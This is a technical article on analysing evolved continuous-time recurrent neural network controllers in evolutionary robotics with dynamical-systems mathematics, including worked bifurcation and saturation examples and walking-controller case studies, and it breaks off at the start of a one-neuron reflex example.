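# Dynamical-systems analysis of evolved neural controllers in evolutionary robotics

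## Evolved neural controllers and the terms used to analyse them

Evolutionary robotics produces controllers for robots and simulated agents by artificial selection. A computer generates a batch of random controllers, tests each one, and makes the next batch from altered copies of those that did best. The controller is often a small recurrent neural network, whose neurons connect back to one another so that its activity depends on its own past as well as on sensor input. Such networks have enabled agents to walk, steer, remember, and sort objects into categories. But nobody designed them, and a list of their connection strengths explains very little about how they work. To find out, researchers use the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how quantities change over time under a fixed rule and where those changes lead.

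Two groups began this work in the early 1990s. At Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, Randall Beer and colleagues evolved networks that made a simulated insect walk. At the University of Sussex, Inman Harvey, Philip Husbands and Dave Cliff worked towards mobile robots that could see. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) set out the Sussex programme in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*. Floreano, another early worker in the field, credits the three with introducing the field's name. Their motive was partly practical. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands argued in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* that sophisticated behaviour needs complex processing between sensors and motors, and that designing it by hand would probably become prohibitively difficult. They also wanted to understand the networks they evolved. In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, Husbands, Harvey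 and Cliff (1993) combined qualitative and quantitative methods to explain how their networks produced robust behaviour.

Beer's motive was closer to a physicist's. In a talk on the programme, *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents* (2002), he pointed out that no living preparation let researchers study nervous system, body and environment all at once. Physicists had learned about motion from frictionless planes, and he proposed that cognitive scientists learn from "frictionless brains", idealized nervous systems in idealized bodies that researchers would evolve and then analyse.

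### The evolutionary procedure

A controller is represented as a list of numbers, one for each adjustable property of the network. Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer (2021), in *A Neuromechanical Model of Multiple Network Rhythmic Pattern Generators for Forward Locomotion*, describe the usual cycle. The computer generates a population of random lists. It builds the network that each list specifies, runs it, and assigns it a score, called its fitness. It then selects lists with high scores, recombines parts of them, mutates some of the numbers, and scores the new population. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the experimenter ends the search.

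For example, in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), Stolting and Beer evolved three-neuron networks to imitate the pyloric circuit, a group of neurons that drives rhythmic muscle movements in the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Fifteen numbers specify each network. A network scored 0.05 points for each neuron whose output repeatedly rose and fell across a threshold. If all three did so, each of three conditions on the order in which bursts of activity started and stopped could add another 0.05. A network that met every requirement scored 0.3. Starting from 100 random networks, the program copied and mutated the highest scorers and removed the lowest. After 100 rounds, the best network usually had the right rhythm.

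That score does not depend on the fifteen numbers themselves, so any set of weights that yields the right bursts will do, however strange. Analysis is needed because, unlike an engineer's design, an evolved controller works before anyone can explain its mechanism. Experimenters do not always score behaviour alone. Olivares and colleagues, who were modelling a crawling worm, also rewarded rhythmic activity in one class of motor neurons at the frequency of the animal's body bends. Because the scoring favoured that rhythm, finding it in those neurons cannot count as a discovery.

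The experimenter also decides which parameters the search can vary. The worm model would have had around 300 neural parameters if every neuron could differ. Olivares and colleagues made its seven repeating units identical, which cut the number of free parameters to 44, including one for the muscles.

Scoring is the slow part, whether it takes place in simulation or on hardware. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing The Light*, used a purpose-built apparatus with real visual input. Whitley (2024), in *Neuroevolving Electronic Dynamical Networks*, notes that each candidate requires a new simulation of the network's differential equations, which can take minutes to hours when the network is complex. Evolution has nevertheless remained the main way to find networks of this kind that produce a desired behaviour, according to Yoder, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning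 for Central Pattern Generation in Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks*. One attraction is that evolution can use almost any score the experimenter can measure. Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, whereas the pyloric score changes in steps of 0.05.

### The network equation

Most of the networks in this literature are continuous-time recurrent neural networks, or CTRNNs. For a network of $N$ neurons, the state of neuron $i$ changes according to

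$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The state $y_i$ is a single number, loosely the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and $dy_i/dt$ is its rate of change. A neuron with a larger time constant $\tau_i$ responds more slowly. The term $-y_i$ is a leak, which pulls the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. A neuron may also have a connection to itself, $w_{ii}$. The connection carries neuron $j$'s output, $\sigma(y_j+\theta_j)$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. It is steepest in the middle, with a slope of 1/4, and nearly flat at both ends, where the neuron is in saturation and hardly responds to further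 changes. The bias $\theta_j$ shifts the range of states over which neuron $j$ is sensitive. The term $I_i$ is input from outside the network, usually a sensor reading multiplied by its own weight, as in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*.

A fully connected network of $N$ neurons therefore has $N^2$ weights, $N$ biases and $N$ time constants, which gives the fifteen parameters of the three-neuron pyloric example. Evolution moves the population through parameter space, which has one axis per parameter, while each network's state moves through a state space with one axis per neuron.

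One reason to use this equation is its simplicity. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, calls it arguably the simplest continuous-time model with both the nonlinearity and the feedback of nervous systems. Another reason is that it has several biological interpretations. A model neuron's output can represent the average firing rate of a spiking cell, the graded signal of a cell that does not spike, or the activity of a whole population of similar cells.

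The other standard reason is a theorem of Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura, which later papers usually cite in its 1993 journal version. An earlier text, Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, contains the proof. For any smooth rule of motion in $n$ variables, any finite time $T$ and any error $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a CTRNN with $n$ output neurons and some number of hidden neurons whose output neurons, started from suitable states, stay within $\varepsilon$ of the true trajectory up to time $T$.

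The proof starts from an older result, that a feedforward network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Funahashi and Nakamura apply it to the function that assigns a velocity to each point of the system they want to copy, and then embed the copy in a recurrent network with more dimensions. A small error in velocity accumulates, of course. If the approximate velocity is off by at most $\varepsilon_1$, the trajectories can drift apart by as much as

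$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{L}\left(e^{LT}-1\right),$$

where $L$ measures how sharply velocity can change from one point to the next. For any fixed $T$ one can make $\varepsilon_1$ small enough to compensate, usually at the price of more hidden neurons. The bound grows exponentially with $T$, however, so the argument gives no assurance about what the copy does in the long run, and the long run is where attractors matter. Funahashi and Nakamura also assumed a network without external input. Bishop has since proved a version for recurrent networks that holds over unlimited time and allows random inputs.

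*Continuous-Time Machine Learning (2026)*, a recent survey, treats the 1993 result as the reason this equation became the canonical form for continuous-time neural computation. For evolved controllers, the result is a weaker argument than its frequent citation suggests. It guarantees that a sufficiently large network exists, but most analysed controllers have only a handful of neurons, and it does not show that an evolutionary search would find such a network. Small CTRNNs are useful in practice because one can write down their equations and make progress in analysing them.

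### One neuron with a self-connection

A single neuron connected to itself is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Its equation is

$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + w\,\sigma(y+\theta) + I.$$

The state stays put when the right-hand side is zero. Such a point is an equilibrium. To find all of them, write $x = y + \theta$ and let $J = I + \theta$ stand for input plus bias. The condition for an equilibrium becomes

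$$J = x - w\,\sigma(x).$$

The number of values of $x$ that satisfy this for a given $J$ depends on $w$. The slope of the right-hand side is $1 - w\,\sigma'(x)$, where $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the slope of the sigmoid and never exceeds 1/4. If $w$ is 4 or less, the slope is never negative, so the curve always rises and each $J$ has exactly one equilibrium. If $w$ is above 4, the curve rises, falls and rises again, and each $J$ between its local minimum and local maximum has three equilibria.

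An equilibrium is stable if the state returns to it after a small push. Near an equilibrium, a displacement shrinks if $w\,\sigma'(x) < 1$ and grows if $w\,\sigma'(x) > 1$, so the outer two of the three equilibria are stable and the middle one is unstable. Because $\sigma'(x)$ is at most $1/4$, two stable states require a self-weight above 4, which makes self-excitation strong enough to overcome the leak.

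Now set $w = 6$. The edges of the dip lie where $\sigma(1-\sigma) = 1/6$, which gives $\sigma = \tfrac12(1 \pm \sqrt{1/3})$, or about 0.2113 and 0.7887. The corresponding values of $x = \ln\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}$ are $-1.317$ and $1.317$. Putting these back into the equilibrium condition,

$$J = -1.317 - 6(0.2113) \approx -2.585, \qquad J = 1.317 - 6(0.7887) \approx -3.415.$$

The neuron is bistable when input plus bias lies between these two numbers and has a single stable state otherwise. Beer gives the edges for any self-weight of at least 4:

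$$J = \ln\frac{w-2\pm\sqrt{w(w-4)}}{2} - \frac{w\pm\sqrt{w(w-4)}}{2}.$$

At $w = 4$ the two edges meet at $J = -2$, a point that mathematicians call a cusp.

The neuron's state space is a line, the range of possible values of $y$. When the bias is $-3$ and the input is zero, the equilibria are at about 0.42, 3 and 5.58. The neuron's phase portrait is a drawing of this line with arrows showing which way the state moves. The arrows point away from 3 and towards the other two equilibria, which are attractors. The neuron's output is about 0.07 at the lower attractor and about 0.93 at the upper one. Every state below 3 lies in the basin of attraction of the lower attractor, and every state above 3 lies in the basin of the upper one.

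Suppose the neuron is in the lower state and the input slowly increases. The output rises slowly to about 0.21. When the input passes 0.415 ($J$ passes $-2.585$), the lower attractor merges with the unstable point and both disappear in a saddle-node, or fold, bifurcation. Only the upper attractor remains, and the output climbs to 0.96. If the input then decreases, the output stays high until the input falls below $-0.415$, where the upper attractor disappears in the same way and the output drops to about 0.04. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. It gives the neuron a memory, because the output at zero input depends on which of the two thresholds the input crossed last. Olivares and colleagues included self-connections in their worm model because recordings from nematode neurons show both graded and bistable cells, and changing one weight turns the model neuron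 from one kind into the other.

Oscillation needs at least two neurons because a single neuron cannot produce a limit cycle, the closed trajectory that underlies a steady rhythm. A single neuron's state moves along a line, so it could return to a point it has left only by reversing direction. It cannot reverse under constant input because the direction of change at each point on the line is fixed.

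### Changing input

The phase portrait above is for a neuron with constant input. When the input varies, the portrait changes while the state is still moving through it, so the attractors alone are no longer enough to predict what the neuron will do.

The same neuron shows the difficulty when it starts in the lower state and its input switches from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5 only the upper attractor exists, so the portrait for that input implies that the neuron will switch on. It does so slowly, because the lower attractor vanishes at an input just below 0.5 and the state still moves slowly through the region where it used to be. Integrating the equation shows that the state takes about fifteen time constants to pass 3. If the input returns to zero after ten time constants, the state falls back to 0.42 and no trace of the pulse remains. During the pulse the neuron was never at an attractor, and its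 behaviour depended as much on the input's duration as on its size.

Analysts usually respond by clamping the input, which means holding it at one value while they draw the phase portrait, then repeating this at the next value. They treat the working network as a system that passes through the resulting series of portraits. This is reliable if the input changes slowly compared with the network. If it changes quickly, the behaviour may depend on the transient motion between attractors, which analysts then have to follow directly. Analysis is harder still for an agent in its surroundings, because the network's output moves the body and the movement alters the next input. Much of the theory still leaves out these effects. *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks (2025)*, for example, considers only networks with no input and constant parameters.

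### Three tests of understanding

An accurate description of a network's attractors can still leave much unexplained, and what counts as an explanation varies between papers in this field. Three tests show these differences.

One test of an account is whether it predicts how the agent or network will respond to an untried perturbation. A description of normal operation is not enough to do this, as the pyloric networks show. Stolting and Beer collected 100 of these networks whose neurons burst in the same order and with similar timing. When they shifted the same two biases, the effect differed between networks. The shift could only deform the rhythm, put the bursts in the wrong order, or stop one or more neurons from bursting.

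Another is derivation, meaning whether the account gets from the weights, biases and time constants to the behaviour or redescribes activity that the researcher recorded from a simulation. The figures $-3.415$ and $-2.585$ count as derived because they follow from the self-weight alone. A derivation need not produce a closed-form solution. Even for a two-neuron network, Beer's equations for the cusp points generally have to be solved numerically, but the calculation still starts from the parameters, unlike a plot of recorded trajectories.

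The remaining test is whether the account holds for other networks that evolved on the same task. An evolutionary search starts from random parameter values and changes them at random, so each run can produce a different network. In Stolting and Beer's 100 networks, seven of the fifteen parameters varied over more than 94% of the range that the search allowed. Networks with different parameters may still share a mechanism. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect (2026)*, a survey of neural computation, reports that networks trained on the same task end up with very different weights but the same arrangement of equilibria. If that were also true of evolved controllers, a careful analysis of one would explain many. The pyloric networks give some reason for caution, because networks with similar rhythms responded differently to the same disturbance. The scoring also matters. When Stolting and Beer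 rewarded only the order of the bursts and not their timing, the successful networks produced eight distinct types of rhythm.

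## Mathematical results on the dynamics of small networks

Some properties of CTRNNs follow from the equation alone, whatever task a network evolved to perform. Beer (1995), in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, began to work these out using elementary analysis and numerical studies. He gave a fairly complete account of the dynamics of one- and two-neuron circuits, and a few results for larger ones.

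A circuit of two neurons can have more equilibria than a single neuron, and it can also oscillate. Two unconnected copies of the self-exciting neuron with weight 6 and bias $-3$ have nine equilibria, because each neuron has three. Four are stable, one for each combination of on and off. Four are saddles, which attract trajectories along one direction and repel them along another. The middle one repels in every direction. Connecting the neurons can eliminate all the equilibria except the middle one, which still repels. This happens when neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with weight 2, neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2 with weight $-2$, and the biases are reset to $-4$ and $-2$ so that the middle equilibrium still has both outputs at one half. The outputs stay between 0 and 1, so the states stay bounded. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded trajectory in a plane that never approaches an equilibrium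 must approach a closed loop, so this circuit oscillates.

Two standard results about motion in a plane limit which two-neuron circuits can oscillate under constant input. If both cross-connections excite, or both inhibit, every trajectory settles at an equilibrium, so oscillation needs one connection of each sign. It also needs at least one self-weight above 4, because a closed loop can exist only if small patches of state space expand somewhere inside it, and the leak shrinks every patch unless self-excitation overcomes it. An evolutionary search that kept both self-weights below 4 would therefore never find a two-neuron pattern generator that runs without sensory feedback.

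In a chaotic system, a bounded trajectory never repeats and tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two neurons with constant input cannot produce chaos, because their trajectories lie in a plane and cannot cross. Beer found a chaotic circuit with three neurons, so even a small evolved controller may behave in complex ways.

### A two-neuron oscillator

The following circuit has numbers that are easy to check by hand. Both time constants are 1, both self-weights are 4.5, neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with weight 1, and neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2 with weight $-1$. The biases are $\theta_1=-2.75$ and $\theta_2=-1.75$, and there is no external input. With $x_i = y_i+\theta_i$ as before, the equations are

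$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 - 2.75 + 4.5\,\sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 - 1.75 - \sigma(x_1) + 4.5\,\sigma(x_2).$$

A nullcline is the curve on which one of the variables momentarily stops changing. For neuron 1 it is

$$\sigma(x_2) = x_1 - 4.5\,\sigma(x_1) + 2.75.$$

With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical, the nullcline of neuron 1 rises from minus infinity near $x_1 \approx -2.36$ to a low peak at $(-0.69,\ 0.23)$. It then falls through the origin to a shallow trough at $(0.69,\ -0.23)$ and rises without bound as $x_1$ approaches 2.36. The peak and trough lie at $x_1 = \mp\ln 2$, where the slope of the sigmoid is $1/4.5$. The nullcline of neuron 2 is the same curve rotated 90° anticlockwise about the origin.

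Equilibria are the points where the nullclines cross. The origin is the only one, with both outputs at 0.5 and the original states at $y_1=2.75$ and $y_2=1.75$. Suppose there were another with $x_1>0$. On the nullcline of neuron 2, $x_1$ is positive only when $x_2$ is below $-1.24$ or between 0 and 1.24. If $x_2<-1.24$, then $\sigma(x_2)<0.23$, but $\sigma(x_2)$ is never below 0.44 on the nullcline of neuron 1 when $x_1>0$. If $0<x_2<1.24$, then $\sigma(x_2)>0.5$, which on the nullcline of neuron 1 requires $x_1>1.24$ and so $\sigma(x_1)>0.77$. But for $x_2$ in this range, $\sigma(x_1)$ reaches only 0.56 on the nullcline of neuron 2. The nullclines are symmetric about the origin, so the same argument excludes $x_1<0$.

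To find the stability of an equilibrium, write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the slopes of the two sigmoids there. Small displacements then change according to the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix} (w_{11}s_1-1)/\tau_1 & w_{12}s_2/\tau_1 \\ w_{21}s_1/\tau_2 & (w_{22}s_2-1)/\tau_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are the growth rates of the displacements, and an imaginary part means that the displacement rotates. At the origin both slopes are $1/4$, which gives

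$$A=\begin{pmatrix} 0.125 & 0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.125 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 0.125 \pm 0.25i.$$

The positive real part makes the equilibrium unstable. A small displacement spirals outwards, growing about 23-fold with each turn of about 25 time constants. The states stay bounded, with $y_1$ between 0 and 5.5 and $y_2$ between $-1$ and 4.5, so the spiral must approach a limit cycle.

### Finding bifurcations without finding equilibria first

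The rhythm depends on the biases, so it is useful to know exactly where in parameter space it disappears. In *Parameter space structure of continuous-time recurrent neural networks*, Beer (2006) derived exact expressions for the local bifurcation manifolds of networks of any size. These manifolds are the curves or surfaces in parameter space on which the number or stability of equilibria changes. With these expressions, one can locate the manifolds without repeatedly changing a bias slightly, solving for the equilibria numerically and testing their stability.

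The calculation works because the biases do not appear in the matrix $A$ except through the slopes. One can fix the weights, ask which slopes put the equilibrium on the edge of a bifurcation, and only then work out the biases that produce those slopes. A saddle-node bifurcation requires the determinant of $A$ to be zero, which for two neurons means

$$(1-w_{11}s_1)(1-w_{22}s_2) = w_{12}w_{21}s_1s_2.$$

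The time constants cancel, so they don't affect where saddle-node bifurcations occur. They do affect Hopf bifurcations, in which an equilibrium changes stability and a limit cycle appears or disappears around it. A Hopf bifurcation requires a pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues, which in a two-neuron circuit means that the diagonal entries of $A$ must add up to zero and its determinant must be positive.

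For the oscillator above, the Hopf condition is $4.5(s_1+s_2)=2$. Each slope is $\tfrac14-(o-\tfrac12)^2$, where $o$ is the neuron's output, so the condition becomes

$$\left(o_1-\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(o_2-\tfrac12\right)^2=\tfrac{1}{18}.$$

In terms of outputs, the Hopf bifurcations therefore lie on a circle of radius 0.236 centred on $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The determinant is positive all the way round. Each point on the circle corresponds to one pair of biases, which follow from the equilibrium conditions:

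$$\theta_1=x_1-4.5\,o_1-o_2,\qquad \theta_2=x_2+o_1-4.5\,o_2.$$

Now lower $\theta_1$ from $-2.75$ while $\theta_2$ stays at $-1.75$. The equilibrium moves, and it reaches the circle at $o_1\approx0.539$ and $o_2\approx0.732$. There $x_1\approx0.156$ and $x_2\approx1.007$, so

$$\theta_1 \approx 0.156-2.425-0.732 \approx -3.00.$$

At $\theta_1 \approx -3.00$, the eigenvalues are about $\pm0.186i$. The standard test on the higher-order terms shows that the limit cycle is stable and shrinks to a point as $\theta_1$ falls to this value, while its period approaches about 34 time constants. Just below $-3.00$, the equilibrium is stable and nearby trajectories spiral into it. By symmetry, the same change happens when $\theta_1$ rises to about $-2.50$.

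Because input and bias add, the circuit oscillates for constant inputs to neuron 1 between about $-0.25$ and $0.25$. If this circuit were an agent's controller, sensor input that stayed within those limits would modulate the rhythm, and input that crossed them could start and stop it. The weights and biases make both possible, but which one occurs depends on what the agent's sensors encounter as it moves.

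### Saturation and effective dimensionality

The saddle-node condition also explains the large-scale layout of parameter space. If neuron 1 is deep in saturation, $s_1$ is nearly zero and the condition reduces to $w_{22}s_2=1$, which is the fold condition for neuron 2 on its own. The saturated neuron supplies only an almost constant input. When Beer plotted the manifolds of small networks, the outermost saddle-node surfaces followed this pattern. He called these surfaces extremal, and they mark where individual neurons enter or leave saturation.

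Daniels (2006), in *Estimating Saturation Volumes in CTRNNs*, puts the resulting classification simply. A neuron is saturated off if its output is always near 0 whatever the other neurons do, saturated on if its output is always near 1, and active if it can respond to them. To classify a neuron, one compares its possible inputs with the two edges of its bistable range. For a self-weight of 4.5 the edges are

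$$\ln 2-3\approx-2.31 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln 2-1.5\approx-2.19.$$

Neuron 1 in the oscillator receives between 0 and 1 from neuron 2. It is off when $\theta_1<-3.31$, because even the largest input then leaves it below the lower edge, and on when $\theta_1>-2.19$, because even the smallest input leaves it above the upper edge. Neuron 2 receives between $-1$ and 0, so it is off when $\theta_2<-2.31$ and on when $\theta_2>-1.19$. In the plane of the two biases, both neurons are active inside a square with sides of about 1.11. Four strips, each 0.11 wide, extend from the square, and in each strip one neuron is active and the other saturated. Both neurons are saturated in the four corner areas that make up the rest of the plane.

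The number of active neurons is the network's effective dimensionality. If neuron 1 is off, the two-neuron circuit behaves like a single neuron and cannot oscillate, whatever its weights. The circuit may also fail to oscillate when both neurons are active. With $\theta_2$ at $-1.75$, both neurons are active for $\theta_1$ between $-3.31$ and $-2.19$, but the equilibrium is unstable in somewhat less than half of that range.

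These boundaries are approximations that become exact as the neurons saturate fully. They are rough at a self-weight of 4.5, where a neuron just past the lower edge counts as off but can still have an output of about 0.19. At a self-weight of 6, that output is 0.04. Below a self-weight of 4 there is no fold, so the boundary is a matter of convention. In *Saturation Probabilities of Continuous-Time Sigmoidal Networks*, Beer and Daniels (2010) replaced the sigmoid with three straight lines and used the points where they meet as the boundaries. They describe the exact choice as somewhat arbitrary.

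If the biases of this oscillator were drawn at random between $-10$ and 10, a range typical of evolutionary searches, both neurons would be active in about 0.3% of draws. That figure applies only to one set of weights, but Beer and Daniels also calculated the probability when both weights and biases are random. Beer's earlier method needed more than 250 million four-dimensional integrals to find the chance that all the neurons in a four-neuron network are saturated. Beer and Daniels reduced the problem to one-dimensional integrals, and this case needs only 30 of them. They also compared their formula for the chance that every neuron is active with a million random networks of each size.

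When all biases and weights are drawn uniformly between $-10$ and 10, the probability that every neuron is active first falls as the network grows, then rises towards 1. It rises because each additional neuron widens the range of input that the others might receive. This widens the range of biases at which they are active, until it includes almost every permitted bias. In large networks, the average active range grows by about 2.5 at each end for every neuron added. Doubling the range of the biases makes the rise occur in larger networks, while doubling the range of the cross-weights makes it occur in smaller ones.

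When Beer and Daniels drew the biases between $-20$ and 20, two-dimensional dynamics were more likely in a four-neuron network than in a two-neuron one. The probability that exactly one neuron was saturated started near 0.9 for a single neuron, then fell almost to 0.1 as the network grew, climbed back above 0.2 and finally declined towards zero. It rose temporarily because a larger network has more neurons that could be the saturated one.

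A neuron counts as active if its parameters do not force it into saturation for every possible input, but it may still be saturated in every state the network visits. The result therefore does not show that large random networks nearly always have rich dynamics. It also depends on the extended definition for weak self-connections. If every neuron must have a self-weight above 4, and so a genuine fold, the probability contains a factor of $0.3^N$ for self-weights between -10 and 10, which is 0.0024 for five neurons. The calculation is most useful for comparing the parameter ranges from which a search draws its first population. It does not predict how selection will change that population, because evolution does not sample parameters uniformly.

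### Codimension-2 bifurcations

Saddle-node and Hopf bifurcations have codimension 1. The codimension of a bifurcation is the number of parameters that one has to adjust together to reach it, and its manifold has that many fewer dimensions than the full parameter space. In the plane of two biases, codimension-1 bifurcations therefore lie along curves and codimension-2 bifurcations are isolated points, often where curves meet. Beer derived the necessary conditions for all five types of generic local codimension-2 bifurcation in a 2021 preprint, which appeared in a journal as *Codimension-2 parameter space structure of continuous-time recurrent neural networks* (2022).

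| Bifurcation | What happens there | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cusp | Two saddle-node curves meet and end | 1 |
| Bogdanov–Takens | A Hopf curve ends on a saddle-node curve | 2 |
| Bautin | A Hopf bifurcation switches between creating stable and unstable cycles | 2 |
| Fold-Hopf | The saddle-node and Hopf conditions hold at once, with three eigenvalues involved | 3 |
| Hopf–Hopf | Two separate pairs of eigenvalues become imaginary together | 4 |

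Beer derived explicit conditions for bifurcations in circuits of one, two and three neurons. For four neurons, he treated only the Hopf–Hopf bifurcation, which requires at least four.

The circuit with self-weights of 6 and cross-weights of 2 and $-2$ provides an example. A Bogdanov–Takens bifurcation requires two zero eigenvalues, so with equal time constants both of these must hold:

$$6(s_1+s_2)=2, \qquad (1-6s_1)(1-6s_2)+4s_1s_2=0.$$

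In the solution, one slope is $(1+1/\sqrt{10})/6\approx0.219$ and the other is $(1-1/\sqrt{10})/6\approx0.114$. Either neuron can have the larger slope, and each slope occurs at two outputs, one on either side of 0.5, so there are eight pairs of biases. One pair, $\theta_1\approx-5.06$ and $\theta_2\approx-1.97$, gives outputs of 0.675 and 0.869. The weaker oscillator, with self-weights of 4.5, has no such pairs because it would need a slope of 0.270, which is above the sigmoid's maximum.

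Codimension-2 points help locate bifurcations that a local calculation would miss. For example, a curve of homoclinic bifurcations emerges from a Bogdanov–Takens point. At a homoclinic bifurcation, a limit cycle grows until it touches a saddle and vanishes, and its period increases without limit as it approaches the saddle. Nothing changes at any equilibrium, so the bifurcation can't be detected from the matrix $A$. Beer used the codimension-2 points as starting points for tracking several such global bifurcations numerically. This is important for analysing pattern generators, because a homoclinic bifurcation can end their rhythm.

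### Center-crossing networks and evolutionary search

Beer's 1995 analysis led him to suggest strategies for directing evolutionary searches towards promising parts of parameter space. Mathayomchan and Beer (2002) tested one of them in *Center-Crossing Recurrent Neural Networks for the Evolution of Rhythmic Behavior*. In a center-crossing network, the nullclines of all the neurons intersect at their centres of symmetry, so each neuron's sigmoid is centred on the range of input it receives.

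The biases follow directly from the weights. The total input to neuron $i$ from the network is halfway along its range when all the outputs are one half, and the bias has to cancel that amount:

$$\theta_i=-\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_{ij}.$$

For the worked oscillator, the formula gives $-(4.5+1)/2=-2.75$ and $-(-1+4.5)/2=-1.75$, which are the biases it already had. This pair of biases lies at the exact centre of the square in which both neurons are active, and $-2.75$ is also midway between the two Hopf bifurcations. The formula does not guarantee a rhythm, because the two unconnected neurons with self-weight 6 and bias $-3$ also satisfy it and always settle at equilibria.

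Mathayomchan and Beer evolved networks for a simple walking task and found that good oscillatory circuits evolved significantly more often and more quickly when the first population was seeded with center-crossing networks rather than random ones. The advantage was especially large when mutations were small. They suggest that evolution can easily reach a wider range of dynamics from a center-crossing population. The layout of the two-neuron bias plane makes this plausible, because a small mutation rarely moves a network out of a large region where its neurons are saturated, while a network that starts in the middle of the active region has many bifurcations nearby.

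The experiment is good evidence that the theory identifies regions where rhythms are easier to find. It is much weaker evidence about how the successful walkers work, since a lineage that starts from a center-crossing network can evolve away from it. Knowing whether a network has a limit cycle is not enough to determine how the walker works either. The rules for two-neuron rhythms assume constant input, and a network with no limit cycle at any constant input can still drive a leg back and forth if the leg's movement keeps switching the network from one equilibrium to another.

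## Case analyses of walking controllers, from reflexes to internal rhythms

Walking was one of the first tasks for which researchers analysed evolved networks in detail, and some of the walkers had no rhythm of their own. In 1992, Beer and John Gallagher evolved walking controllers for a simulated six-legged insect. Each leg had a foot that could be up or down, two effectors (simplified muscles) that swung the leg forwards and backwards, and a sensor that reported the leg's angle. Five fully connected neurons controlled each leg. Three were motor neurons, one for the foot and one for each direction of swing, and two were interneurons with no assigned function. Each leg's network had 40 parameters, including a sensor weight for every neuron. All six legs used copies of the same network, with connections between neighbouring legs, and the score was the distance the insect walked forwards in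 a fixed time.

A walking insect of this kind has 30 neurons, six leg angles and a moving body, so its phase portrait is hard to draw. For analysis, Beer and his colleagues mostly used a body with a single leg.

### What the leg contributes

Gallagher and Beer's *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents* gives the rules for a later version of this leg. The combined torque of the two effectors swings the leg when the foot is up and pushes the body when the foot is down. The leg can push only while it is within 30° of vertical. It can stretch further with the foot down, but the body then coasts, and it stops immediately if the foot lifts or the leg reaches about 57°.

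Even this crude body favours some ways of walking over others. Suppose the push is a constant force $F$ on a body of mass $M$. Starting from rest, the body covers a distance $D$ in time

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2MD}{F}}.$$

The body is slowest at the start, so it takes 71% of the time to cover the first half of that distance. Lifting the foot stops the body, so two half-steps take 1.41 times as long as one full step, and the leg also has to swing forward an extra time. Selection for distance therefore favours long steps, although step length is not part of the score.

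A recording of the neurons alone would not explain why a walker with long steps beat one with a faster rhythm. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, found that they had to analyse the mechanics of the body before they could relate neural activity to behaviour. (CPG stands for central pattern generator.)

### Evolving with and without feedback

The main experiment of 1992 varied the leg-angle sensor. Beer and Gallagher evolved some networks with the sensor always working, some with no sensor signal at all, and some with a signal that was present at some times and missing at others. In all three conditions they obtained insects that walked well, with the tripod gait of fast-moving real insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing. The networks differed in what happened when the experimenters then removed the sensor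 signal:

| Feedback during evolution | Type of controller | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always present | Reflexive | Stops walking |
| Always absent | Central | Walks as before |
| Unreliable | Mixed | Walks, but less well |

The fitness score did not directly reward reflexes or internal rhythms. If feedback is always available, a network can use the leg's movement to time its steps, and selection does not favor a rhythm that would also work without feedback. If the sensor is always absent, only an internal rhythm can keep the legs moving. Unreliable feedback penalizes networks that depend on the sensor but rewards those that use it when it is available.

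A mixed generator has its own limit cycle, which the sensor signal adjusts. This adjustment is most useful when the body changes. If a leg becomes heavier and swings more slowly, a purely central generator cannot detect the change and lifts the foot on the old schedule. In *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking*, Gallagher (2001) evolved single-leg controllers with unreliable sensing and a body whose physical properties could change. He analysed nearly four hundred of them and described general principles that explain how all the mixed generators he obtained work, so these findings do not depend on one well-chosen example. In a companion paper, *Evolution and analysis of non-autonomous neural networks for walking*, he turned to reflexive generators. A non-autonomous network is one whose equations change over time because of an outside signal, here the angle of the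 leg.

The classification predicts from the conditions of evolution alone what happens when the sensor is removed, but it does not explain how any particular network produces its rhythm. "Central" means only that the rhythm needs no sensors. In *Characterizing the Role of Homeostatic Plasticity in Central Pattern Generators*, Stolting, Beer and Izquierdo evolved 20 circuits for the pyloric rhythm in which the neurons continually adjusted their own weights and biases to keep their activity within a target range. When they switched the adjustment off, neurons in 13 of the circuits stopped oscillating. Six circuits kept the rhythm with worse timing, and one improved. These circuits had no sensory input, yet in most of them the rhythm depended on a second process inside the network. Beer and Gallagher's walkers had fixed parameters and so avoid this complication, but it would arise for a biological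 circuit that kept its rhythm without sensors.

### How a reflex produces steps

A reflexive controller can be as small as one neuron. Take the self-exciting neuron with weight 6 and bias $-3$, and connect it to a leg-angle sensor:

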